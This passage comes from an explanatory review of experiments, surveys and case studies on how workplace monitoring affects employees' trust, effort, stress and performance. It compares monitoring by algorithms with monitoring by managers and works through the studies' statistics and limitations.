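### When the costs shrink or disappear

Later experiments found that control did less harm, and sometimes none. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) review several of them in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) found that the drop in willing effort did not always cancel what employers gained from control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) found that fewer workers cut their effort in response to control online than in a laboratory. The laboratory workers also did more to reward an employer who did not control them.

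Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) found that the hidden costs vanish when people regard control as legitimate. They proposed that control is more likely to seem legitimate if it isn't aimed at one particular person, or if it protects something the employer already owns. A rule that everyone must log the hours they bill to clients would probably meet the first condition, but if Marta, the hypothetical analyst, were the only one asked to log her hours, she would want to know why her manager had singled her out.

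Office software usually covers a whole team or company, so it is less of a personal insult. But Riener and Wiederhold (2016) found that even weak monitoring reduced effort where people had social ties, and most employees know their manager much better than paired strangers know each other. In a field experiment, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) found that the workers who were initially most motivated reacted worst. An employer could therefore see no change in average output even though the workers who least needed monitoring were putting in less effort.

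### What the manager learns

Distrust can also persist because of how managers interpret what they see. In a 1958 experiment, the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked participants to supervise two fictitious subordinates. The two did similar work, but participants monitored one more than the other. Afterwards, participants trusted the less-monitored subordinate more.

A likely explanation is that the supervisors credited the monitored subordinate's good work to the monitoring. Suppose a manager happens to check on Tom every day and on Marta once a month, and both do well. She concludes that Marta is conscientious and that Tom needs checking, so she keeps checking Tom, and his good work never leads her to trust him. The difference in trust can last for years even if she had no reason to single him out at the start.

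In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) found that people can also make the opposite mistake. In their first experiment, 80 pairs played at least ten rounds of a trust game. In each round the sender received five points and chose how many, if any, to pass to a partner. The experimenters quadrupled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. The sender saw what the partner returned in monitored rounds, but learned the results of the other rounds only at the end of the experiment.

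Some partners knew in advance which rounds the sender would see. They returned more than the sender had passed in 88 percent of monitored rounds but only 35 percent of unmonitored ones. The senders knew their partners had this advance notice, and passing points in unmonitored rounds earned them no profit on average. Yet 69 percent of them passed points in every round, monitored or not. Senders risked more points in unmonitored rounds the more often they had seen the partner cooperate, from an average of 2.3 before any cooperation to over 4.5 after more than 13 cooperative rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that the senders mistook compliance for trustworthiness.

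Good behaviour under monitoring is hard to interpret, which led Strickland's supervisors to give monitored people too little credit and these senders to give them too much. The supervisors may have noticed the monitoring because they were comparing two people who differed in little else, while each sender had only one partner to judge.

Unannounced checks help somewhat, because employees don't know which hours the manager will check. She then gets a fair sample of how they work when they might be checked, which still differs from how they would work if she never checked.

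### Letting an algorithm decide

If monitoring does damage because it signals distrust, it should do less damage when the employer isn't the one deciding whether to monitor. But the employer should also lose a benefit. Workers may reciprocate the trust of an employer who chooses not to control them, but they have no reason to reciprocate when a computer makes that choice. In an experiment by Burdin and colleagues (2018), workers did put in more effort when their employer had waived control than when a neutral third party had.

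Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested whether this applies to software. They analysed 244 pairs of participants, again playing worker and employer, in an online experiment at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Unlike Kosfeld and Falk's workers, these workers did a real if tedious job, dragging up to 50 sliders to the exact midpoint of a line within 90 seconds. The worker and the employer each earned 12 points for every correct slider, and 200 points were worth one euro.

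Participants played five rounds with the same partner and were paid their earnings from the first round and one of the other four, drawn at random. Before each round, either the employer or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the pair. A worker who fell short earned nothing for that round, while the employer still earned 12 points per slider. Workers had averaged about 23 sliders in a practice round, so almost anyone could manage 4, but 26 was hard for at least half of them.

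The algorithm chose at random, with equal chances, but participants knew only that an algorithm would decide on the employer's behalf. Human employers imposed the minimum in 44.5 percent of rounds, so workers faced control about equally often in both groups.

Over the five rounds, workers did better when a human employer imposed the minimum than when one left them free. Based on Kosfeld and Falk's results, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had predicted the opposite. When the algorithm decided, the minimum made no detectable difference. The height of the minimum didn't matter in either case.

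Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe this as a motivating effect of human control, but their estimates allow a less flattering interpretation. Workers performed equally well whether a human or an algorithm imposed the minimum, and about as well when an algorithm left them free. Only those whom a human employer left free did somewhat worse. People may have eased off a little when a person let them, which agency theory would predict but which does not fit the gratitude that Burdin and colleagues found.

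None of this is very certain. The gap between the effects of human and algorithmic control had a p-value of 0.058, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 6 percent of the time if there were no difference. In the first round alone, which Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had planned to analyse separately, neither control nor its source had any detectable effect. The algorithm imposed the minimum at random, but the human employers chose when to impose it, so the workers they controlled may have differed systematically from those they left free.

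### What happened to trust

After the last round, each pair played a trust game once. Each player received 100 points. The worker could send any number of these to the employer, the experimenters tripled that number, and the employer decided how much to send back. Sending points makes the worker vulnerable to the employer's choice, so the game fits the definition of trust fairly well. However, generous people and people who like to gamble will also send more.

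Workers sent 56 points on average. Those who had been under control were less likely to send anything, whether the analysis considered only the first round or counted all the rounds with a minimum. Control had no detectable effect on how many points workers sent. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling suggest that control may prevent some people from trusting at all without reducing how much the others trust.

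In the paper's abstract, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling attribute the loss of trust to control by a human. Their main results don't support that emphasis, because workers controlled by a human were about as likely to send something as those controlled by the algorithm. Human control could still have reduced trust more if workers whom a human had left free were unusually trusting. The results hint at this among men but not among women. However, only 79 of the workers were men, and Dorner and Fellner-Röhling warn against firm conclusions about gender. In their discussion, they write that control reduced the likelihood of trust whoever exerted it.

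The algorithm's decisions reduced workers' trust in the employer, which is odd because the employer had no influence over those decisions. Workers may have blamed the employer anyway because the employer stood to gain from their effort. Losing a round's pay to an arbitrary rule could also have made them less willing to send money to anyone.

Workers' ratings of control fit the distrust theory better than their behavior does. On a five-point scale, those with a human employer rated their motivation at 3.39 under control and 4.01 without it. Those with the algorithm gave almost identical ratings, 3.81 and 3.83. Workers also rated control as less benevolent when it came from a human (51 against 58 on a scale from 0 to 100). The gap was largest for the minimum of 4 sliders, at 51 against 70. Perhaps workers see only suspicion when a person insists on something everyone would do anyway. Even so,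 workers under human control produced more than those a human had left free, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask employees how monitoring affects their motivation.

The experiment differs from office work in several ways. Nearly all the participants were students, aged 24 on average, and the most they could lose was the pay for 90 seconds of work. The software observed only the number of correct sliders.

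The random algorithm also involved less human intention than workplace software does, because nobody in the experiment had chosen to use it or set its rules with a particular group of workers in mind. In an office, a manager has bought the software and decided which measures to switch on, so employees can still see distrust in those choices. Workers in the experiment could send points only to a person, so the results concern trust in the employer and can't show whether anyone trusted the algorithm.

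### Two sets of experiments that disagree

Other researchers have asked more directly whether people prefer to have software or a person monitor them, and have reached opposite answers.

Schlund and Zitek (2024) found in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* that people react worse to monitoring by software than by a human. In one of their four experiments, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to invent themes for an amusement park. Some believed that an AI was monitoring them, though the "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was an account the researchers had created. A research assistant monitored the others. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park.

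Participants monitored by the supposed AI came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. When invited to comment on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, as did 7 percent of the other group. One student complained that "the AI monitor went off" while people were only trying to think.

The assistant had spoken to the students in person, which could have made the message gentler. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages and a silent Zoom account in both groups. The gap narrowed but remained, with 6.2 ideas under the AI and 7.7 under the assistant. Participants also felt less autonomy under the AI (3.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). This reduced autonomy seemed to explain their complaints but not their lower output, which may have had another cause, such as distraction.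 Neither experiment included a group without surveillance, so the AI may have discouraged people or the assistant may have spurred them on.

In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found the opposite preference in five experiments with 3,499 participants. In the first, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a practice test. An algorithm alone analysed the data in one version, and a person was involved in the other. The students expected to use the version they picked, and 79 percent picked the algorithm-only version.

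In the second, 215 MBA students compared two job offers from companies that tracked employees' social interactions with electronic badges. They were more willing to take the job where only an algorithm analysed the data (3.5 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale). They expected to worry less about other people's judgement there and to feel more autonomous.

People still preferred no monitoring to tracking by an algorithm. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the badge experiment with a third company that didn't monitor anyone, participants preferred that company to both of the others. In another experiment, 82 percent of people who imagined a job without monitoring said they liked it, compared with 47 percent for tracking by an algorithm and about 41 percent for tracking by a person.

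### What could explain the disagreement

Different questionnaires are not to blame, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their questions about autonomy from Raveendhran and Fast's.

Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains much of the difference. They asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person (2.5 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). When it was to give them feedback for their own development, the difference was negligible (3.2 against 3.0). An algorithm that only offers advice can't do employees much harm if it assesses them wrongly, but a person who offers advice may still think less of them.

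This can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose of the tracking. They told some of 1,101 employed adults that the company would use the badge data only for employees' own development, and others that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. In both cases, people accepted tracking by the algorithm more readily than tracking by a person. When the data would be used for decisions, average acceptance was 2.9 for the algorithm and 2.6 for a person.

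The two teams also removed the human in different ways. All of Raveendhran and Fast's participants faced the same tracking device, and the experiments varied whether a person would also look at the results. Without that person, employees have one less observer to worry about, which agrees with the study by Wolff and colleagues in which people objected to managers' access to their data. In Schlund and Zitek's experiments, an algorithm replaced a human judge. People tend to believe that algorithms can't take context into account, so they may feel they have to act in ways a machine won't misread. One student quoted in Schlund and Zitek's paper tried to sit "like a mannequin" during exams that software monitored for cheating.

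Loss of context may also matter outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that loss of context is a key and neglected reason why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it. They surveyed 435 European workers on online platforms in three waves.

The tasks also support this explanation. A slider is either at the midpoint or not, so the Viennese workers had no reason to fear that an algorithm would misjudge them. They described its control as no more hurtful than a person's. Deciding whether a quiet group is idle or thinking requires interpretation, and participants reacted badly to the supposed AI in that task.

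Employees may therefore want different things from the same system. If Marta spends an hour on the phone to her doctor, she would probably prefer that only software knew. If she spends two hours at her desk teaching a new colleague and the software logs that as uninterrupted time, she needs a person who can understand what happened. Nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment that varies both who sees the data and how much interpretation the data needs.

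In many office systems, software analyses the data and a manager reads the results. This could give employees the drawbacks of both, since the software may miss the context and the manager may still think less of them. A manager who asks questions before drawing conclusions could correct some of the software's mistakes, but she would have to learn even more about her staff.

Both teams' results support software that gives feedback only to the employee. But Raveendhran and Fast's participants rated their willingness to accept the badge at 3.3 out of 7, below the midpoint of the scale, even when an algorithm analysed the badge data and the company promised to use them only for employees' own development.

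## What studies of real workplaces find about trust

An employee may depend on the same manager for ten years and judges a new monitoring system partly by how that manager has treated her, whereas players in a trust game risk a few euros with a stranger for a few minutes. Researchers have studied trust in real workplaces mostly with questionnaires. On average, employees who report more monitoring also report less trust, but the size of the difference depends on whose trust the researchers measured and how they asked about monitoring.

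### Employees' trust in their employer

In *Electronic monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*, Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) used a 2012 survey of 500 randomly sampled Australian employees to study trust in management. After adjusting for differences in personal characteristics, jobs and workplaces, they found that monitoring was associated with lower trust on average. When they analysed manual and non-manual workers separately, they found this association only among manual workers.

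The survey doesn't establish that monitoring leaves office workers' trust intact. Splitting 500 people into two groups makes a weak relationship in either group hard to detect, and a clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other don't show that the groups differ. The survey also predates much of the software that now analyses office work.

Kalischko and Riedl, in *On the consequences of electronic performance monitoring in organizations*, found a clear relationship between monitoring and trust in the organisation among people who work mainly on computers. They analysed 1,119 online questionnaires from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which employees rated statements such as "I trust that my employer will always try to treat me fairly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

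They then estimated a model in which monitoring affects privacy invasion, trust, stress and performance, some of which also affect one another. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary around the average. For example, the −0.300 in the table means that among people who feel the same degree of privacy invasion, those whose perceived monitoring is one standard deviation higher have trust 0.3 standard deviations lower on average.

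| Assumed cause | Assumed effect | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived monitoring | Privacy invasion | 0.645 |
| Perceived monitoring | Trust in the organisation | −0.300 |
| Privacy invasion | Trust in the organisation | −0.096 |
| Perceived monitoring | Stress | 0.465 |
| Trust in the organisation | Stress | −0.100 |
| Perceived monitoring | Self-rated performance | −0.060 |
| Trust in the organisation | Self-rated performance | 0.365 |
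| Privacy invasion | Self-rated performance | No clear relationship |
| Stress | Self-rated performance | No clear relationship |

Kalischko and Riedl call avoiding perceived privacy invasion the "regulation screw" with which employers can improve trust, stress and performance. Their figures only weakly support this for trust. The indirect path from monitoring to trust, through privacy invasion, has a strength of about −0.06 (0.645 × −0.096), compared with −0.30 for the direct path. Privacy invasion therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the total relationship between monitoring and trust. An employer that made its monitoring feel less intrusive, without otherwise changing employees' view of it, could expect only a small gain in trust.

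In the model, monitoring is linked to performance more through trust than directly. Multiplying monitoring's total relationship with trust (−0.36) by trust's relationship with performance (0.365) gives −0.13, about twice the direct relationship between monitoring and performance. But employees rated their own work, and people who think they are doing well may trust their employer more for that reason.

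A more serious problem is how Kalischko and Riedl measured monitoring. One statement in their survey was that the employer has too many ways of monitoring and recording what employees do with computers and communication tools. Employees who agree are reporting both that monitoring exists and that they object to it, so a heavily monitored employee who thinks the monitoring is reasonable would disagree. Kalischko and Riedl also acknowledge that they did not check whether employers actually monitored the respondents. The coefficient of −0.300 is therefore good evidence that people who think their employer monitors too much trust it less, but weaker evidence about how a particular piece of software affects trust.

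### Whether employees feel trusted

In *Significance of Monitoring and Control for Employees' Felt Trust, Motivation, and Mastery*, the Norwegian researchers Bernstrøm and Svare (2017) measured monitoring more concretely and asked about felt trust, the employee's belief that management trusts her. They analysed answers from 3,015 employees in a 2014 national survey. Employees reported whether their workplace had each of several kinds of monitoring, such as electronic access control, registration of working time, and monitoring of email, phone use or web pages. They also rated statements such as "Management trusts that I am doing the best I can."

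Employees who reported more kinds of monitoring felt less trusted. The coefficient was −0.105, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.149 to −0.060, so the relationship is unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. It is small, though. Given how widely the answers varied, each additional kind of monitoring went with felt trust lower by roughly

0.105 × 1.09 / 1.52 ≈ 0.08 points

on a six-point scale, where 1.09 is the standard deviation of felt trust and 1.52 that of the number of kinds of monitoring. Employees' control over decisions at work had a coefficient of 0.447, about four times as large. If Marta, the hypothetical analyst, can decide how to build her forecasts, this probably tells her more about what her manager thinks of her than the badge reader at the front door does.

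Bernstrøm and Svare also tested Frey's idea that monitoring weakens motivation because it makes people feel distrusted. Employees who felt more trusted were more motivated by the work itself, and monitoring had no further relationship with motivation once felt trust was taken into account. This matches Frey's prediction, but the indirect relationship between monitoring and motivation through felt trust was tiny (−0.035).

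In a later Norwegian study, *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance*, Flatøy and Lund-Tønnesen (2025) found little sign that monitoring makes employees feel less trusted by management, although it was related to their intention to leave. They suggest that employees' sense of being trusted was relatively robust partly because Norway is a high-trust society and partly because employees may see some monitoring as appropriate or helpful.

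The two Norwegian studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, since a fall in trust of only 0.08 points for each kind of monitoring also suggests that trust is fairly robust. Monitoring is common in Norway. *Monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*, a survey by the Norwegian research institute Fafo, found that 59 percent of employees had at least one of 11 monitoring systems at work and 36 percent had at least two. When most workplaces log who comes in and out, an employee is unlikely to see the log as a judgment of her character.

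The result on intention to leave matters because an employer who checks only whether staff still feel trusted could miss that some want to leave. People can believe that management trusts them and still want a job where nobody reads their email. They may also still feel trusted while trusting management less, and neither Norwegian result shows whether that happened.

### Notice and freedom

Some field researchers have examined how employers introduce monitoring. Alder, Noel and Ambrose (2006) studied internet monitoring and employees' trust in their organisation. According to Bernstrøm and Svare's summary, trust was an important link between how an employer introduced the monitoring and employees' attitudes to their jobs. On this account, advance notice would improve attitudes by preserving trust. Kalischko and Riedl, citing the same study, write that employees tend to see monitoring with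 little transparency as dictatorial and purposeless.

The *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, introduced monitoring poorly. According to *Workplace Surveillance*, an overview by the business-ethics research group Ethical Systems, the newspaper put boxes under journalists' desks that used heat and motion to detect whether anyone was sitting there. Management said the boxes were for sustainability, and other uses emerged only gradually. Journalists objected that they often do their most important work away from their desks, and the company removed the boxes after pressure from the union and the public. Nobody measured trust before and after, but an employer that acts this way gives its staff a reason to doubt its next explanation as well.

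Monitoring may also undo the benefits of giving people more freedom. Jensen and Raver (2012) studied workplaces that combine surveillance with self-management, in which employees organise their own work. According to Ethical Systems, the usual benefits of self-management, including greater trust, are unlikely to appear when surveillance is also present. Employees seem to give more weight to being monitored than to the freedom they are given.

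Bernstrøm and Svare's figures don't settle whether this is right. They estimated separately how monitoring and control over decisions each relate to felt trust, so their model adds the two effects together. To test whether surveillance cancels the benefit of freedom, they would have had to compare how much freedom matters in closely monitored workplaces and in others. If Jensen and Raver are right, an employer who introduces flexible hours and activity tracking at the same time might get no credit for the flexible hours.

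### Council Delta

Questionnaire results are averages over people whose experiences may differ widely. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* examines those experiences through a case study of a UK local council, called "Council Delta" to protect its identity. For the study, Kayas interviewed 26 managers and 23 employees for 32 to 87 minutes each, observed meetings, and read internal documents.

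The council employs several thousand people, in jobs from social care to road maintenance. Its software records how tasks progress and reports workload, attendance patterns and response times for departments, teams and individuals. The council also uses Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building reports and automating tasks, to track targets and deadlines.

Monitoring increased trust in several cases. One manager saw from the data that a communications assistant had too much work and gave some of it to other people. The assistant told Kayas that this had built trust. A human resources team leader defended an employee against an unfair complaint by using performance records to show that the employee had followed the correct procedure. A maintenance technician liked having a record in case someone questioned their work, because "it makes you feel like your side of the story matters."

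Kalischko and Riedl cite research in which platform workers generally favoured monitoring of their output because it proved they had done the work and made it harder for the platform to withhold their pay.

Other accounts from the council are much less positive. A planning officer had "seen people pulled up because of one bad week", although management had described the monitoring as a means of learning and support. The officer also resented that some teams were monitored and others were not, and that senior managers were exempt. A senior finance executive said the Power Platform had been introduced without explanation and that several employees seemed unsure what it collected or why. A visitor information assistant thought a team leader who couldn't make a decision without checking a dashboard lacked the confidence or knowledge to lead.

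These complaints reflect different reasons for distrust. Managers look incompetent when they depend on a dashboard, while the council looks unprincipled when it exempts senior staff. Better training in reading the data might help with the first complaint, but it wouldn't help with the second.

Kayas's interviews also show that one person can hold both views. A family support worker felt safe because a record would show that they had followed the right steps, but also said that managers who judge people by numbers without understanding the job do not seem to know what they are doing. A questionnaire would combine these views into a single score, perhaps near the middle, that would not show the worker's reasons.

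A community engagement officer was told at the start what the reporting tools tracked and why, which made it easier to believe the line manager. The officer was more critical of the council as a whole: "They say we're trusted to manage our own work, but then everything's tracked." This is similar to what Jensen and Raver found about self-management. The officer still trusted the manager while having doubts about the organisation, and a question about "management" would not separate the two.

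Managers had to deal with the same contradiction. One team leader described being told to build trust with staff while reporting everyone's figures each week. A finance director said that the council trusts its people but needs performance data to "demonstrate that trust is well placed". By Mayer and colleagues' definition this is an odd kind of trust, since it is supposed to hold whether or not the manager can check. The director may simply have meant that a public body has to account for its spending, which is a fair reason to keep records, but employees hear the word "trust" and notice the checking. One participant said that the constant talk of trust "feels like a script". (The study presents this person as an employee but lists the same participant number as a corporate director, so it's unclear whose complaint it was.)

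Trust at the council seems to be easier to lose than to regain. A director warned that once staff decide monitoring is about control, it is very hard to change their minds. In *Smart Tech is all Around us*, Weibel, Schafheitle and van der Werff propose a theory that could explain why. Technology that turns work into data, they suggest, creates small, erratic surprises that remind employees how vulnerable they are. Employees who had taken their employer's good intentions for granted then start to weigh the evidence for them. Suppose Marta's manager casually mentions how late she sent an email last Thursday. The monitoring hasn't changed, but she may reconsider every earlier assurance about what he can see.

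The interviews show that monitoring can support trust as well as damage it, and they provide plausible reasons for both. They can't show how often either happens, because Kayas chose participants to cover a range of jobs and ranks, not to represent the council's workforce. Kayas also began the analysis with ability, benevolence and integrity already in mind, so it is unsurprising that the accounts fit those three headings. Managers who describe their own use of the data as caring may be flattering themselves, although employees gave some of the same kinds of examples.

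### Why monitored workplaces might have less trust anyway

The surveys compare people at one point in time, so the lower trust in monitored workplaces could have come before the monitoring. *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on The Decision to Electronically Monitor* (Alge and Ballinger, 2002) examined what leads a manager to monitor subordinates. Kalischko and Riedl treat monitoring as the cause in their own model, but they cite later work by Alge and colleagues for the finding that a lack of trust in employees leads to more monitoring.

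An invented example shows how much this can matter. A company has 100 teams. In half of them managers and staff get on well, and employees rate their trust in management at 5 out of 7. In the other half they don't, and the rating is 3. Managers install monitoring in 10 of the high-trust teams and 30 of the low-trust ones, and it has no effect on anyone's trust. Average trust in the monitored teams is

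(10 × 5 + 30 × 3) / 40 = 3.5

and in the other 60 teams it is

(40 × 5 + 20 × 3) / 60 ≈ 4.3.

A survey would find a gap of 0.8 points, and a researcher might well attribute it to the software, even though the software had no effect. Adjusting for job type or company size, as Holland and colleagues did, would not remove the gap unless those characteristics also reflected how well people got on beforehand.

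A third event, such as the discovery of a theft or the layoff of a tenth of the staff, can also lower trust and increase monitoring in the same month without either change causing the other.

Another difficulty is that surveys usually rely on employees to report monitoring, which they may not know about. In Bernstrøm and Svare's sample, 31 percent did not know whether their employer monitored their email. Employees who already feel distrusted may be more inclined to assume that they are monitored and report it.

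Bernstrøm and Svare tested whether suspicion explained their result. If it did, they reasoned, felt trust should be related to monitoring that employers can hide, such as reading email, but not to monitoring that everyone can see, such as electronic access control. They found a negative relationship between felt trust and every kind of monitoring they listed. The relationship was statistically significant for all of them except phone tapping, which only 45 employees reported.

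Suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain everything. The cause could still run the other way, with distrust leading to monitoring, since a distrustful manager can install a visible time clock as easily as a hidden email scanner. Bernstrøm and Svare also warn that people with a strong sense of mastery at work may be more likely to assume that management trusts them.

The bias can also hide harm. *Contested Transparency* (2023), a study of more than 21,000 European establishments, found that workplaces with formal employee representation, such as a works council, use more digital monitoring. A comparison of similar establishments on either side of a cutoff suggests that representation itself increases monitoring.

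If employee representatives also increase trust, perhaps by negotiating limits on how managers use the data, monitored workplaces would start with higher trust. A simple survey might then show no relationship even if monitoring lowered trust in all of them. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the survey estimates, and researchers can't correct for the bias without knowing why each employer adopted monitoring.

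### How distrust and monitoring feed each other

Distrust can be both a cause and a result of monitoring. A manager who doubts her staff might install tracking software. They take it as a sign of distrust, and some start to avoid it, perhaps by leaving the office to take calls or moving conversations to their own phones. The manager sees gaps in the data, concludes that people have something to hide, and adds more monitoring. Ethical Systems cites Anteby and Chan (2018) for this self-fulfilling cycle, in which managers justify closer monitoring by pointing to employees' efforts to avoid it.

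Such a loop need not spiral out of control. Suppose each extra unit of monitoring lowers employees' trust by a units, and each unit of lost trust leads the manager to add b more units of monitoring. One unit of monitoring then leads to another ab units, those lead to (ab)², and so on. If ab is less than 1, the total settles at

1 / (1 − ab).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, ab is 0.2 and the total is 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter to the monitoring the manager first planned. If ab is 1 or more, monitoring keeps growing until something such as cost, the law or mass resignations stops it.

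The surveys give at best a rough estimate of a and no estimate of b. If the small Norwegian coefficient reflected a real effect on trust, the loop would usually die out quickly, unless managers reacted very strongly to lost trust. But an average can hide a few departments where the loop doesn't die out quickly. One of Council Delta's division heads said the council's software was built to escalate anything that looked unusual. Such a system could raise b without any manager intending it, because more alerts give managers more occasions to question people, whatever they thought of them before.

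The loop could presumably also run in reverse, if a manager stops tracking log-in times and finds that the work still gets done. But she has to take the risk of stopping first, which is hardest for managers who trust their staff least.

### What it would take to separate cause from effect

A better test would measure the same employees' trust before and after their employer introduced monitoring, and compare the change with that among employees who were not yet monitored. Large companies often make this possible by introducing software in stages. For example, half the departments might get a new dashboard in January and the others in July. Between December and June, trust in management might fall from 4.6 to 4.2 in the first group and from 4.5 to 4.4 in the second. The second group's fall of 0.1 suggests what would have happened without the dashboard, so the dashboard's estimated effect is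 a fall of 0.3.

The estimate depends on the assumption that trust in the two halves would otherwise have changed in the same way. If management started with the departments it worried about most, trust there may already have been declining faster. Choosing the order by lottery would solve this. The researcher would also have to measure trust before the company announced the plan, because employees whose monitoring starts in July may start worrying in January. If they did, the comparison would understate the harm.

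The surveys by Holland and colleagues, Bernstrøm and Svare, and Kalischko and Riedl do not follow people in this way. The studies with stronger designs, described earlier, measured other things: Nagin and colleagues studied shirking, Kala and Lyons studied output and satisfaction, and van Zoonen and colleagues studied compliance with surveillance.

The evidence is also thin on the records that office software now analyses. Bernstrøm and Svare asked about email monitoring but not about calendar statistics, measures of meetings or maps of who talks to whom, and their survey took place in 2014. Kalischko and Riedl's questions were too general to separate one kind of data from another. At Council Delta, the systems mostly tracked tasks, deadlines and attendance.

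Ethical Systems describes one case that comes closer. A company it calls TechWiss had a programmer who kept missing deadlines, and its records would have justified dismissal. Monitoring data showed that the programmer worked mostly alone, so the company provided training instead, and the programmer's performance improved dramatically. This resembles the helpful episodes at the council, but the account covers only performance, not trust. Colleagues who heard that the company had studied whom the programmer worked with might have felt reassured or wondered what it knew about them.

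*People analytics and trust when transparency reveals too much* reports an experiment that deals more directly with dashboards of this kind. In it, 438 German knowledge workers read scenarios about people analytics, software that analyses data on employees to inform decisions about them. The introduction of this software lowered their trust in the organisation and made them more inclined to leave, mainly because of privacy concerns, not the system's sophistication. Those who saw everything on the managers' dashboard reacted substantially more negatively than those who saw only the part meant for employees.

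Being open about monitoring, as employers are usually advised to be, does not always increase trust. The community engagement officer at Council Delta trusted a line manager more after a full explanation, but the German participants trusted the employer less the more they saw. Both reactions make sense if openness helps only when employees can accept what they learn. An employer who showed staff only their own half of the dashboard might get better results in a trust survey, but only as long as nobody saw the other half.

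## Stress, job satisfaction and performance in the pooled studies

Researchers have measured stress, job satisfaction and performance among monitored workers far more often than trust. Two teams have combined this research in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Both found that monitored people are somewhat more stressed, and neither found that they perform better. Employers mostly justify monitoring as a way to maintain performance, so the lack of a measured improvement matters as much as the stress.

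### How monitoring could cause strain

Psychologists use the word "strain" for the harm that stressful work does to people, such as exhaustion or anxiety. According to Robert Karasek's 1979 theory, strain arises when a job demands a lot of people but gives them little say in how to do it. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) summarise the theory in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. In his account, they write, demands heighten people's arousal, and if people have too little freedom to release this energy, it turns into strain and harms them in the long term.

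Monitoring could raise the demands on employees and reduce their control over their work. Suppose Marta's employer starts counting how many forecasts she and the other analysts each finish per week. She may feel that she has to work faster. She may also stop trying new methods, because a failed attempt would lower her count.

The job demands–resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues developed later, adds other resources that help people cope, such as support from a manager. In this model, people burn out when demands outweigh these resources. Monitoring can also reduce strain, as it probably did for the communications assistant at Council Delta whose manager saw from the data that she had too much work.

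Employees feel anxious about being evaluated when managers can see their data, and this anxiety can cause strain even if their workload and freedom stay the same. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026) links algorithmic management to poorer health, partly through frustrated autonomy and a newer anxiety about being replaced by AI.

The strain of being monitored is hard to distinguish from the strain of having a job that is easy to monitor. Simple, repetitive tasks are easier for software to count than complex ones, and they are often tiring and dull even without monitoring. Employers may also simplify work in order to measure it, in which case monitoring would cause strain indirectly. Siegel and colleagues call it an open question whether monitoring is itself a burden or causes harm by changing how employers design jobs.

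### What the average correlations mean

Siegel and colleagues looked for studies that compared monitored people with unmonitored ones or asked employees how much their employer monitored them. They kept 63 studies, with 70 separate samples, from more than 9,600 search results. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome.

| Outcome | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Samples | People |
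|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | .11 | .05 to .17 | 34 | 8,194 |
| Job satisfaction | −.10 | −.16 to −.04 | 16 | 3,258 |
| Performance | −.01 | −.06 to .03 | 32 | 9,497 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | .09 | .02 to .16 | 11 | 2,815 |

Monitored people were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs. They also reported a little more counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing, perhaps because some who felt distrusted wanted to retaliate. The interval for the effect on performance is narrow and close to zero, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

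A correlation of .11 between monitoring and stress is small. Among 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees whose stress levels follow a bell curve, about 54 of the monitored employees would be more stressed than the overall average, compared with about 46 of the unmonitored ones. Monitoring would account for about 1 percent of the variation in stress (.11² ≈ .012).

However, a small shift in the average can have a larger effect on the share of people at the extremes. If 10 percent of unmonitored employees were stressed enough to need help, the same shift would raise the share to about 14 percent among monitored employees. In a company with 10,000 employees, that would mean about 400 more people needing help, if monitoring causes the stress.

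Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects probably have severe consequences, because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is possible, but their averages don't show whether the harm builds up over time or fades as people get used to monitoring.

The averages also conceal large differences between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with stress varies from study to study with a standard deviation of .18. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between

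.11 − 1.96 × .18 ≈ −.24 and .11 + 1.96 × .18 ≈ .46.

On this estimate, monitored people would be *less* stressed in roughly a quarter of settings. For performance, the same calculation gives a range from about −.21 to .19. Monitoring could therefore improve performance in some settings and reduce it in others even though the average effect is zero, so an employer can't predict the effect on its own staff from the average alone.

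### Laboratories, feedback and targets

Siegel and colleagues also compared types of studies to find out when monitoring has worse effects. Some differences look large, but several rest on very few samples. The table gives the correlations, with 95 percent intervals and the number of samples.

| Outcome | Condition | Correlation | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Field studies | .16 (.10 to .23), 21 samples | Laboratory studies | .00 (−.11 to .10), 13 samples |
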